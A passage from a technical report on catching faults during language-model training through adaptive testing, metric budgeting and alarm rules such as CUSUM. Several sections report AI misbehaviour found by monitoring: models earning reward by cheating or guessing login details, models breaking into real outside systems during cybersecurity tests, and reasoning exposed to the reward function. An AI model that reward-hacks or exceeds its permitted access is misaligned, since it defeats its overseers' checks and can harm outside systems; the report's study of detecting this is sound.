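These averages probably overstate the benefit. Sampling noise can't explain why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items. The measure divides by the net change over the run, so a model that barely improves on a benchmark can dominate the average. With 100 random items, the variation was 49.7 on MMLU, where small models often stay close to chance, but only 3.8 on HellaSwag. Adaptive selection cut the HellaSwag figure to 2.0, a more modest but still large gain.

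The method also selected fewer mislabelled items, because these tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's accuracy levelled off in the last 30 per cent of training while its estimated ability kept rising.

Madaan and colleagues warned that methods based on item response theory can make results noisier, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed subsets. The 100 items of tinyBenchmarks, an earlier compressed test, had a variation of 30.5, worse than that of 100 random items. The adaptive method avoids this problem between checkpoints, but Hofmann and colleagues did not compare runs with different random seeds. They also did not plant faults in the runs, so their results show that the curves are smoother, but not that the method detects faults sooner.

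### Predicting many tasks from a few items

A developer usually wants to know about many skills at once. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a handful of a model's answers predicts its results on tasks it has not attempted. The study collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. It describes each model by one general ability and three more specific ones, and each item by weights for how much it draws on each ability.

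They chose items by the V-criterion. Let C be the current covariance matrix of the estimated abilities, k an item's weights multiplied by its discrimination, and p the predicted chance of a correct answer. The uncertainty to reduce is the sum of kₜᵀCkₜ over all the items whose results the developer wants to predict. With T = Σₜ kₜkₜᵀ, adding an item reduces that sum by

p(1 − p)·kᵀCTCk/(1 + p(1 − p)·kᵀCk).

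The program picks the item with the largest reduction, records the answer, updates C and repeats. An item gives a large reduction if it draws on abilities that are still uncertain and that many of the target tasks need.

In each of 20 random splits, item parameters were estimated from 55 models and the method was tested on the other 10. The average error in predicted accuracy on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

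Counting items can be misleading, because some take far more compute than others. With GPT-4o, one puzzle about faulty tables took 60 times as much compute as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's benefit by the average number of tokens earlier models had used on it. This reduced the tokens needed to reach 7 points of error from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Picking just the items that took the fewest tokens did not work well.

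An error of 7 points is acceptable for a rough profile of a model but too large for detecting faults, since the faults considered earlier lowered scores by 1.5 to 5 points. Some of the error arises because the study estimated true performance from 128 items per task, and that estimate has a standard deviation of up to 4.4 points. Errors that repeat from one checkpoint to the next would also cancel when a developer compares the checkpoints. But the study tested finished models, and its main analysis left out reasoning models, so nobody yet knows how much of the error would cancel in a real run.

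### Stopping a test when the score is precise enough

A test with a fixed number of items is sometimes too long and sometimes too short. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once it reached a set precision, it used about 20 HellaSwag items for OLMo1-7B early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built this rule into a system called ATLAS, which they calibrated on more than 3,000 models. They added a third parameter, g, for the chance of getting an item right without the ability it is meant to test:

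p = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If g is 0.25, as it is for blind guessing among four options, an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability provides 0.15a² of information instead of 0.25a². The most informative item is then slightly easier, and the model answers it correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, uses at least 30 items, and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. With a target standard error of 0.1, it used an average of 41 HellaSwag items out of 5,600. Its average error in ability was 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. When ability was converted back into accuracy, the errors were closer, at 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items. On TruthfulQA, 100 random items gave a slightly smaller accuracy error than ATLAS's 48 items, 2.1 points compared with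 2.3.

Errors on HellaSwag were also larger than the stated precision implied. A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.08, but Li and colleagues measured twice that. A team that uses this stopping rule should measure its actual errors on stored results.

An evaluator can stop a test early without item parameters. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test when the 97 per cent interval for the score is narrower than 5 points. The rule is valid only if the evaluator makes sure the items come in random order. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 items and 10 attempts per item, stopping early would have removed between 57 and 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average.

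Those savings are relative to a design with many repeats, which add less information than new items do, so a developer who asks each question once has less to save. Stopping early also raises the risk of missing rare successes, so the tool treats the interval as five times wider when the success rate appears to be below 1 per cent. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 97 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3.5/n, so an interval of 5 percentage points takes about 70 attempts and one of 1 point takes about 350. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would still have a 70 per cent chance of failing all 350.

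### Mixed results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the adaptive Fluid method to six safety benchmarks. They ranked ten held-out models on a subset of each benchmark's items and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order. The table gives the number of items Fluid needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

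| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive items used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

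On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, but this variation did not reliably predict the results. Of the six benchmarks, SafetyBench has some of the widest variation and SimpleSafety has the least. A developer therefore has to try the method on stored results for each benchmark.

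Agreement on rankings is also a lenient test. With ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Successive checkpoints are similarly close neighbours, and the study does not show that six items can tell them apart. The study also notes that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harm and still be easy to manipulate in other ways.

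### When earlier models are a poor guide

All the item parameters are estimated from existing models. Li and colleagues tested how well they work for newer models by calibrating on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing on 322 later ones. On ARC's science questions, the error in accuracy rose from 3.2 points to 4.4. That is tolerable, but the comparison covers only one benchmark and does not separate out models that outperform every model in the calibration set.

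If no earlier model solved a group of items, the calibration gives all of them the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these items, and the program then has no basis for choosing the most informative ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the parameters regularly with new results. A developer can use stored answers from its own recent models for this, but new abilities will always appear before there is data on them.

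Estimating a single ability across several benchmarks can also hide a decline on one of them. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during pre-training, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability across all six benchmarks, its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the statistical model gave more weight to items that followed the general trend. They went back to fitting a separate model for each benchmark.

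*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, makes the related point that ability differs from accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different items. In the two-parameter model, the estimate from a given set of items depends only on the total discrimination of the items answered correctly, so items that separated earlier models poorly have little effect on it.

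An adaptive test would rarely include items that are easy for the model, but a fault may break something that every healthy model can do. Suppose healthy checkpoints pass 98 per cent of 200 easy items, and a bug in the handling of instructions lowers this to 90 per cent. The expected number of failures rises from 4 to 20, an increase of eight standard deviations. If the same bug lowered the score by 8 points on 200 items that healthy checkpoints pass half the time, the drop would be only 2.3 standard deviations. Easy items can therefore be much better at exposing a specific breakdown, although items at the 50 per cent level are best for measuring a general change in ability.

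### Finding rare failures

Finding rare failures depends more on covering many kinds of input than on measuring an average precisely. A test of 50 randomly chosen items has a 5 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 items.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that a small subset of inputs accounts for most failures, and that models with indistinguishable benchmark accuracy can differ substantially in how often they fail. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000, and 90 per cent of its failures fall within 1 per cent of the inputs. Finding a failure with 95 per cent probability takes about 30,000 random inputs, but about 330 from the risky subset. Sampling from that subset is also a form of adaptive testing, but it looks for inputs that are likely to cause failures instead of those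 the model gets right half the time. It still needs a broad search first to find the subset, and a new fault may cause failures in a different one.

### Comparing checkpoints that took different tests

An adaptive test may give each checkpoint different items, which loses some of the benefit of reusing the same ones. The loss is small if the item parameters are correct, because the ability estimate already accounts for item difficulty. If the parameters are wrong, changing the items can shift the estimate even when the model's ability has not changed.

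The simplest remedy is to choose a set of items that suits the current stage of training and keep it for a while. An item with a discrimination of 1 loses only 6 per cent of its information when the model's ability moves 0.5 away from the item's difficulty, and 21 per cent at a distance of 1. Items with higher discrimination lose information faster. When the team changes the set, it can run the old and new items on the same checkpoint to see whether the two ability estimates agree.

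A stable set of items also keeps the results useful later. A developer who adapts every test will accumulate records in which two models have answered few of the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) calls such records unpaired.

Choosing items one at a time also takes longer. This hardly matters for short questions, but 50 agentic tasks of 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours in sequence and 20 minutes in parallel. In the reference run, where each hour of delay costs 40,000 dollars over the run, running them in sequence would cost about 650,000 dollars more. Five batches of ten would take 100 minutes and cost about 53,000 dollars more than running all 50 in parallel.

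### Simpler methods and a mixed test

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) argue that item response theory is often unnecessary. Their method selects items whose results are closely related to the total score but not to each other, then predicts the total by regression. With results from 30 earlier models and 5 per cent of the items, it predicted full scores more accurately than the established methods for choosing a fixed subset, including those based on item response theory. It did poorly only when there were very few earlier models. It also handles items whose answers are not scored simply as right or wrong.

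The comparison was with fixed subsets, so it does not refute adaptive testing. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar pattern with more items. At 1,024 items, regression overtook their method for choosing a fixed set, but regression needed a separate model for each task and depends on earlier models just as much. A developer can start with regression to predict a familiar benchmark's full score, and use item response theory for very short tests or to predict results on tasks the model has not taken.

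In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They conclude that adaptive selection can save compute by choosing the most informative items, but that no reduction in size is safe for every benchmark. Random sampling can remain competitive, especially when new models differ greatly from old ones, and telling two similar models apart may take almost the full benchmark. They recommend keeping complete logs of which items each model answered, validating short tests on newly released models, and leaving a comparison unresolved if the items can't separate the models.

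Cutting items also saves proportionally less money, because part of the cost of each pass is fixed overhead. If overhead accounts for $1,200 of the reference run's $4,000 pass, each of the 2,000 items costs $1.40. Running 90 per cent fewer items then lowers the cost of the pass to $1,480, a saving of 63 per cent. Choosing better items also doesn't reduce the fluctuation between checkpoints.

That leaves room for a mixed test. Each pass could contain, for example, 200 informative items kept fixed for a stretch of the run, 200 easy items that healthy models almost always pass, and 200 fresh items drawn at random. Each pass would cost 2,040 dollars, about half as much as the standard pass. The random items show whether the item parameters still fit. At 60 per cent accuracy, the score on one draw of 200 has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and pooling ten passes reduces that to 1.1. If the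 model's accuracy on the random items differs from the prediction by much more than that, the team should rely on random items until it has re-estimated the parameters.

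## Which metrics to track and how to split the budget among them

So far, the standard pass has consisted of 2,000 similar items at about $1.40 each. But a pass can combine several metrics, and the cost per item differs much more between metrics than it usually does within one benchmark. A multiple-choice question may cost a cent to run, while a software task costs several dollars. Different metrics also reveal different faults, so a developer can't choose among them on precision alone.

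### What each metric can reveal

Public prices give a rough idea of costs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the November 2026 prices for the company's best public model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a 1,000-token question costs about a cent to read, a 6,000-token solution costs 24 cents to write, and a 10,000-token transcript costs 8 cents to review. A developer running its own model should pay less. The table uses these figures and takes agentic costs from published benchmark runs.

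| Metric | Rough cost per item | Noise | Time to a result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Nothing extra | Low over many steps | Seconds | Instability, corrupted data |
| Loss on held-out text | 1 cent | Very low | Minutes | The same, plus memorisation of the training text |
| Likelihood of benchmark answers | 1 cent | Low | Minutes | Slow progress in a particular subject |
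| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 cent | Moderate | Minutes | Lost or missing knowledge |
| Generated maths and code | 25 cents | Moderate | Up to an hour | Broken formatting, endless answers, faulty reasoning |
| Agentic tasks | $1 to $12 | High, because tasks are few | Hours | Failures with tools or over many turns |
| Automated transcript review | 8 cents | Depends on the reviewer's errors | Minutes to hours | Reward hacking, false reports of success |

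Held-out text, which the developer keeps out of training, stays the same when the training data changes. A jump in training loss like the one after the K2 Team changed its data therefore may not appear in the held-out loss. But training loss, held-out loss and bits per byte don't show whether the model can write a usable answer. Multiple-choice scores may not either, since a model that never stops writing can still score normally.

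Multiple-choice tests are also a weak guide for safety decisions. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that a high score on questions about a dangerous subject would not lead anyone to stop training, because everyone expects models to memorise facts. Longer tests of what a model can do are more relevant, but they compete with research for compute, and their results can be hard to interpret. In the essay's example, 6 of 100 copies of a model complete a dangerous task, and it is unclear whether the developer should pause.

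Reinforcement learning already produces transcripts, so the only added cost is reviewing them. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model check a sample of episodes from every training step for cheating. On a large family of agentic coding tasks, about 0.06 per cent of episodes earned reward by cheating. Detecting a doubling of that rate at three standard deviations takes about 15,000 episodes, which cost $1,200 to review at 8 cents each. Long coding transcripts would cost more. The reviewer must also rarely flag honest episodes. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the same doubling would be only 1.8 standard deviations.

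### What agentic evaluations cost

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of running three recent models (Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on five agentic benchmarks, as of June 2026. The last column is that cost divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
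| SWT-bench | 500 | $460–810 | $0.92–1.62 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64–674 | $1.19–12.48 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641–2,270 | $1.24–4.39 |

Running SWE-bench Verified daily on the reference run would cost $64,000 to $84,000 in total at these prices, less than 0.2 per cent of the training cost. Other benchmarks cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass of PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Running it daily over the same run would cost $855,000, or 2 per cent of the training cost.

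Spending more on an agent evaluation does not reliably produce a higher success rate. On a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42 per cent of the time. A developer monitoring a training run can choose an inexpensive setup and keep it fixed, since the aim is to compare checkpoints.

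Agentic tests are also harder to shorten. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that developers can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in how they rank models, but agentic ones by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Repeating every task eight times to measure reliability multiplies the compute needed by eight.

Stopping an attempt once its outcome is clear also saves compute. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on earlier agents' transcripts, one to predict success and one to predict failure. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping when either classifier was confident removed 26 per cent of the steps and changed an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. This works less well for finding faults in training. In one of their examples, the agent made the correct edit at step 23 of 45, and an observer could have recorded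 a success at that point. If a fault in training had made the model undo its edits or fail to submit them, stopping at step 23 would have hidden the fault.

### Dividing a budget among three metrics

Suppose the developer combines several metrics into one score, giving metric k the weight wₖ. Each item costs cₖ and has standard deviation σₖ. With nₖ items per metric and independent errors, the variance of the combined score is

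Σₖ wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ,

and the budget requires Σₖ cₖnₖ = B. At the best division, an extra dollar must reduce the variance by the same amount whichever metric it goes to. An extra item of metric k reduces it by wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ², so wₖ²σₖ²/(cₖnₖ²) must be equal for all metrics. Therefore

nₖ = B · (wₖσₖ/√cₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼσⱼ√cⱼ.

This is the cost-weighted form of Neyman allocation. In Jerzy Neyman's 1934 version, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) restates it, every observation costs the same and each group's sample size is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation.

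The reference run's pass has $2,800 left for items after overhead. The table divides it among three metrics with illustrative weights and costs.

| Metric | Weight | Standard deviation per item | Cost per item | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.2 | 0.4 | $0.01 | 3,842 | $38 |
| Generated maths | 0.3 | 0.5 | $0.25 | 1,441 | $360 |
| Agentic tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | $4.00 | 600 | $2,401 |

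Agentic tasks make up a tenth of the items but take 86 per cent of the money. With this split, the combined score has a standard deviation of 1.10 points, not counting fluctuation between checkpoints. Using the same number of items for each metric would raise it to 1.18 points, and spending the same amount on each would raise it to 1.66.

The formula requires standard deviations, which are unknown before testing, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. *Position* proposes estimating them from a small first sample and then dividing the rest of the budget. *TS-Neyman* warns that a small first sample can make a group look much more variable than it is, so a simple rule gives that group too much of the budget. This problem matters little when dividing the budget among whole benchmarks, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong item stays between 0.3 and 0.5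 for any accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent, while the weights and costs vary much more.

The gain over simpler methods can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to group general-knowledge questions and estimate how variable each group was. Using these estimates to decide how many questions to sample from each group gave an average squared error about 16 per cent lower than uniform sampling.

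A precise combined score is not always the best basis for a decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can take too few samples of the prompts that matter most for deciding whether to accept an update. The same problem arises in monitoring. If a fault lowers metric k by δₖ, a dollar spent on that metric adds δₖ²/(σₖ²cₖ) to the squared number of standard deviations by which the score falls, whatever the metric's weight.

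Suppose a fault lowers multiple-choice accuracy by 1 point, maths by 5 and agentic success by 10. Multiple-choice items add the most evidence per dollar, but with a fluctuation of 0.8 points between checkpoints, a one-point drop can never exceed 1.25 standard deviations, however many items are run. With the item counts in the table, the maths score falls by 3.2 standard deviations and costs $360 to measure, while the agentic score falls by 4.6 and costs $2,401. If every fault looked like this one, most of the agentic budget would be unnecessary. The main reason to pay for the agentic test is that it reveals faults that leave the other scores unchanged.

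### When a second metric adds almost nothing

Let d₁ and d₂ be the drops that a fault causes in two metrics, each measured in standard deviations of that metric's noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the two scores. The best weighted combination of the scores falls by D standard deviations, where

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)²/(1 − ρ²).

The second term is what the second metric adds, and it is zero when d₂ = ρd₁. For example, if the first score falls by 3 standard deviations, the second falls by 2.4, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8, the second metric adds nothing, even though it would be a fairly good detector by itself. If the noise were independent, the two metrics together would give a combined shift of 3.8 standard deviations.

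A second metric that the fault does not affect raises D from 3 to 5 at the same correlation of 0.8, because it works as a control. When a weak checkpoint lowers both scores, the developer can attribute the shared part of the drop to ordinary fluctuation.

A similar calculation applies to cheaper substitutes for an expensive metric. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate an expensive score, such as a human expert's rating, by combining it with ratings from several automated judges. The developer collects both kinds of rating on some answers, learns how they are related, and uses many more automated ratings to reduce the noise in the estimate. With unlimited automated ratings, the estimate's variance falls to 1 − R² times its original value, where R² is the share of the variation in the expensive score that the automated ratings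 explain.

If one judge has a correlation of 0.6 with the expert, the variance falls to 64 per cent of its original value. Adding a second, equally good judge lowers it to 28 per cent if the two judges' ratings are uncorrelated, but only to 62 per cent if their correlation is 0.9, which makes the second judge hardly worth using. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that, when the correlations are known, the best division of the budget depends only on those correlations, the variances and the costs. In their experiments, the method relied on the cheaper judges when the budget was small and added better ones as it grew.

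A fault can break a correlation between metrics that held in every healthy model. For example, knowledge and written reasoning usually improve together during training, but a bug in answer formatting would ruin generated answers and leave multiple-choice scores unchanged. A team that tracked only the multiple-choice test would miss the bug. Before dropping a metric as redundant, a team should check how it responds to faults planted in small runs.

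### Using a cheap test to trigger a costly one

A developer can run a cheap test often and run the costly one only after an alarm. Let the cheap test cost c₁, detect a fault with probability β₁ and raise false alarms at rate α₁. The costly test costs c₂ and detects a fraction β₂ of the faults that reach it. If the chance that a fault is present is π, one round of testing has an expected cost of

c₁ + [πβ₁ + (1 − π)α₁]c₂,

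and misses a fault with probability 1 − β₁β₂.

Suppose the multiple-choice and maths items make up a $400 test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the full $4,000 pass, which has 90 per cent power, runs only when that test raises an alarm. If rounds run every eight hours, each costs $622 on average, because only about one in 18 includes the full pass. Each round misses 28 per cent of faults, compared with 10 per cent for the full pass alone, but the next round can catch a missed fault eight hours later.

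If each round has an independent chance β of finding the fault, the average delay is h(1/β − 1/2). This is 7 hours for the two-stage plan and 15 hours for daily full passes. Over the reference run, testing and late detection together cost about $450,000 with the two-stage plan and $950,000 with daily full passes, excluding the cost of investigating false alarms.

These savings disappear if the cheap test does not respond to the fault. The costly test then runs only after false alarms, so each round has a 4.5 per cent chance of finding the fault. The average delay is 7.2 days, which wastes $3.5 million per fault. Removing the cheap test's false alarms would make this worse, because the costly test would then never run.

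The full pass therefore needs its own schedule, based on the faults that only it can reveal. If these make up a quarter of the reference run's faults, or half a fault per run, the square-root rule gives a full pass every 1.7 days. Adding these passes to the two-stage plan brings the total cost to about $840,000, only a tenth less than daily full passes. So most of the advantage of two-stage testing depends on an assumption about how common these faults are, and the team may not have seen any yet.

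Anthropic used two stages on a much larger scale to look for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. At an illustrative 8 cents per review, the second stage would cost about $740,000, compared with $38 million for reviewing every transcript.

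The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is also statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 47 per cent, if we treat the four as an independent sample. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, so a better reviewer would not have caught it.

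Having people do the second stage can create a queue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them manually.

### A few precise metrics or many rough ones

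With 2,000 items, a developer could use them all to test one skill or test 20 skills with 100 items each. At 50 per cent accuracy, item noise gives the single score a standard deviation of 1.1 points and each of the 20 scores a standard deviation of 5 points. A 5-point drop in one skill would therefore be clear with 2,000 items but hard to distinguish from noise with 100.

A precise test of one skill does not help if the fault affects another. Suppose an unforeseen bug lowers one of the 20 skills, chosen at random, by 20 points. The precise test has a 5 per cent chance of covering that skill, while the rough tests cover all 20 and measure the drop as four standard deviations. With 20 scores to watch, the alarm threshold has to rise from 3 to about 3.8 standard deviations to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. One pass then detects the fault 57 per cent of the time, and two passes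 with fresh items detect it 82 per cent of the time.

The rough tests also detect a general decline as well as the single test does, because their average is based on all 2,000 items and is just as precise. The developer has to watch both the average and the individual scores, because a 20-point drop in one skill lowers the average by only one point, which is easy to miss.

Breadth also takes staff time, because someone has to maintain 20 tests and decide how to respond to their alarms. Developers can't plan a specific response to a fault they haven't foreseen, but they can set a general rule. If any rough score falls below its alarm level, an engineer reads the answers from that test and repeats it with more items. Precise tests are still best for faults that a developer expects and knows to be small, and for decisions that depend on an exact score.

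Past faults mostly support using a wide range of checks. A comparison across general benchmarks exposed SmolLM3's seed bug, and talking to the model exposed its missing system messages. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 run, Anthropic found through manual review that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. Its checks before training had missed this, partly because the older models it used were too weak to find some of the loopholes. A later audit flagged about half of the computer-use environments as rewarding hacks or leaving them possible. A noisy score was not the main problem in any of these cases.

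Even broad testing misses some behaviours. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit consists of about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, but the company says it may miss problems that arise in very long tasks or in interactions among several models. An audit of that size would have only a one-in-three chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Anthropic's earlier pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added tests for the behaviour seen in those incidents, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

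Such narrow tests are worth having because faults recur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to the reward function. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a high reward. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Benchmark scores might never reveal this kind of fault, but a program that checks what text the reward function receives could find it using almost no compute.

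This record is biased, because developers can only describe faults they found, and they have little reason to write about a routine drop that a benchmark caught the same day. It therefore probably understates the value of precise tests for ordinary faults. But it still justifies setting aside some effort for reading the model's output without looking for a specific fault. An engineer who reads 50 random transcripts a day has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that appears in one transcript in 20.

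## When a bad score should stop the run: alarm rules and false alarms

A low score can come from a fault or from noise. Halting training after every low score would keep interrupting a healthy run, but waiting for certainty would waste training if there is a fault. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The distribution of a stream of observations changes at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012).

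Factory engineers faced this problem first. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. His rule uses only the latest measurement, so a long series of slightly low ones may never trigger it. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

### CUSUM on ten scores

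Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the score at test t falls below the expected score. CUSUM starts at S₀ = 0 and updates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

The rule raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold b. The allowance k pulls S back towards zero while the run is healthy. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says the best k is half the drop one wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a drop of one standard deviation.

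In the example below, the expected score is 60. The standard deviation is 1 point, close to the noise of a 2,000-item test that reuses its items. A fault after test 4 lowers the model's true score by 1.5 points. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

| Test | Score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 60.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
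| 6 | 57.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 59.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 58.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 58.6 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 57.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 (alarm) |

No score is three standard deviations low, so a Shewhart chart with that limit would not raise an alarm. CUSUM raises one at the sixth test after the fault. The sum was last at zero at test 4, so the checkpoint from that test is a good first guess at the last clean one.

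The formula comes from comparing how probable each score is if there is a fault and if the run is healthy. Let L be the first probability divided by the second. CUSUM adds up log L and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. If the noise follows a bell curve and the fault lowers scores by δ standard deviations, log L = δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the rule above, with k = δ/2.

Page designed CUSUM as a practical method without proving it was the best one. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden gave the first such proof in 1971. He judged each rule by its worst-case delay in detecting a change, across all possible start times and all possible earlier scores. By this standard, CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Both results assume that scores are independent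 and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay in detecting a drop of δ standard deviations is about 2 ln(N)/δ² tests, where N is the average number of tests between false alarms in a healthy run. A drop half as large therefore takes about four times as many tests to detect. For a drop of 1.5 standard deviations, halving the false-alarm rate adds only about 0.6 tests to the delay.

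The next table compares CUSUM with a limit on single scores. Both average one false alarm per 930 healthy tests, or about one per nine reference runs if the team tracks one metric.

| Drop (standard deviations) | Tests to detect it, CUSUM | Tests to detect it, single-score limit of 3.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 197 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

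With a test every 0.87 days, a drop of 1.5 standard deviations would waste about $2.2 million before CUSUM detected it and $6.9 million before the single-score limit did. The single-score limit detects very large drops slightly sooner. A team that doesn't know how large a drop to expect can use both rules and raise both thresholds a little. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a version that estimates the size of the drop from the scores themselves. This version requires storing past scores, which is easy when there are only about a hundred.

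### Shiryaev's rule: stop when a fault is probable enough

CUSUM makes no use of how often faults occur. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem in which the developer has a prior probability, q, that the change happens between one test and the next. For the reference run, q is about 1.9 per cent. If p is the current probability of a fault, the developer first allows for a new one,

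p̃ = p + (1 − p)q,

and then updates on the new score:

p_new = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃).

The rule raises an alarm when p passes a threshold A. If the inputs are right, at most a fraction 1 − A of alarms are false. If the scores are also independent and q is constant, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

For the ten scores above, and a fault that lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the successive probabilities are 0.3, 2.4, 0.4, 1.2, 5, 39, 39, 79, 91 and 99 per cent. These are easier to act on than a CUSUM value because a developer can weigh them against the downsides of each action.

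In the earlier decision at day 45, a pause was justified once the chance of a fault, p, exceeded 4.6 per cent, assuming the developer had no further tests to come. When another test is due in 0.87 days, waiting for it wastes at most $416,000 of training and may avoid a needless $1 million investigation. Waiting cannot be worthwhile once p exceeds 71 per cent, because the expected waste, p × $416,000, is then more than the most that waiting could save on average, (1 − p) × $1 million. The best threshold is lower, because one more test rarely settles whether there is a fault. A threshold of 71 per cent would have raised the alarm at test 8, two tests before CUSUM.

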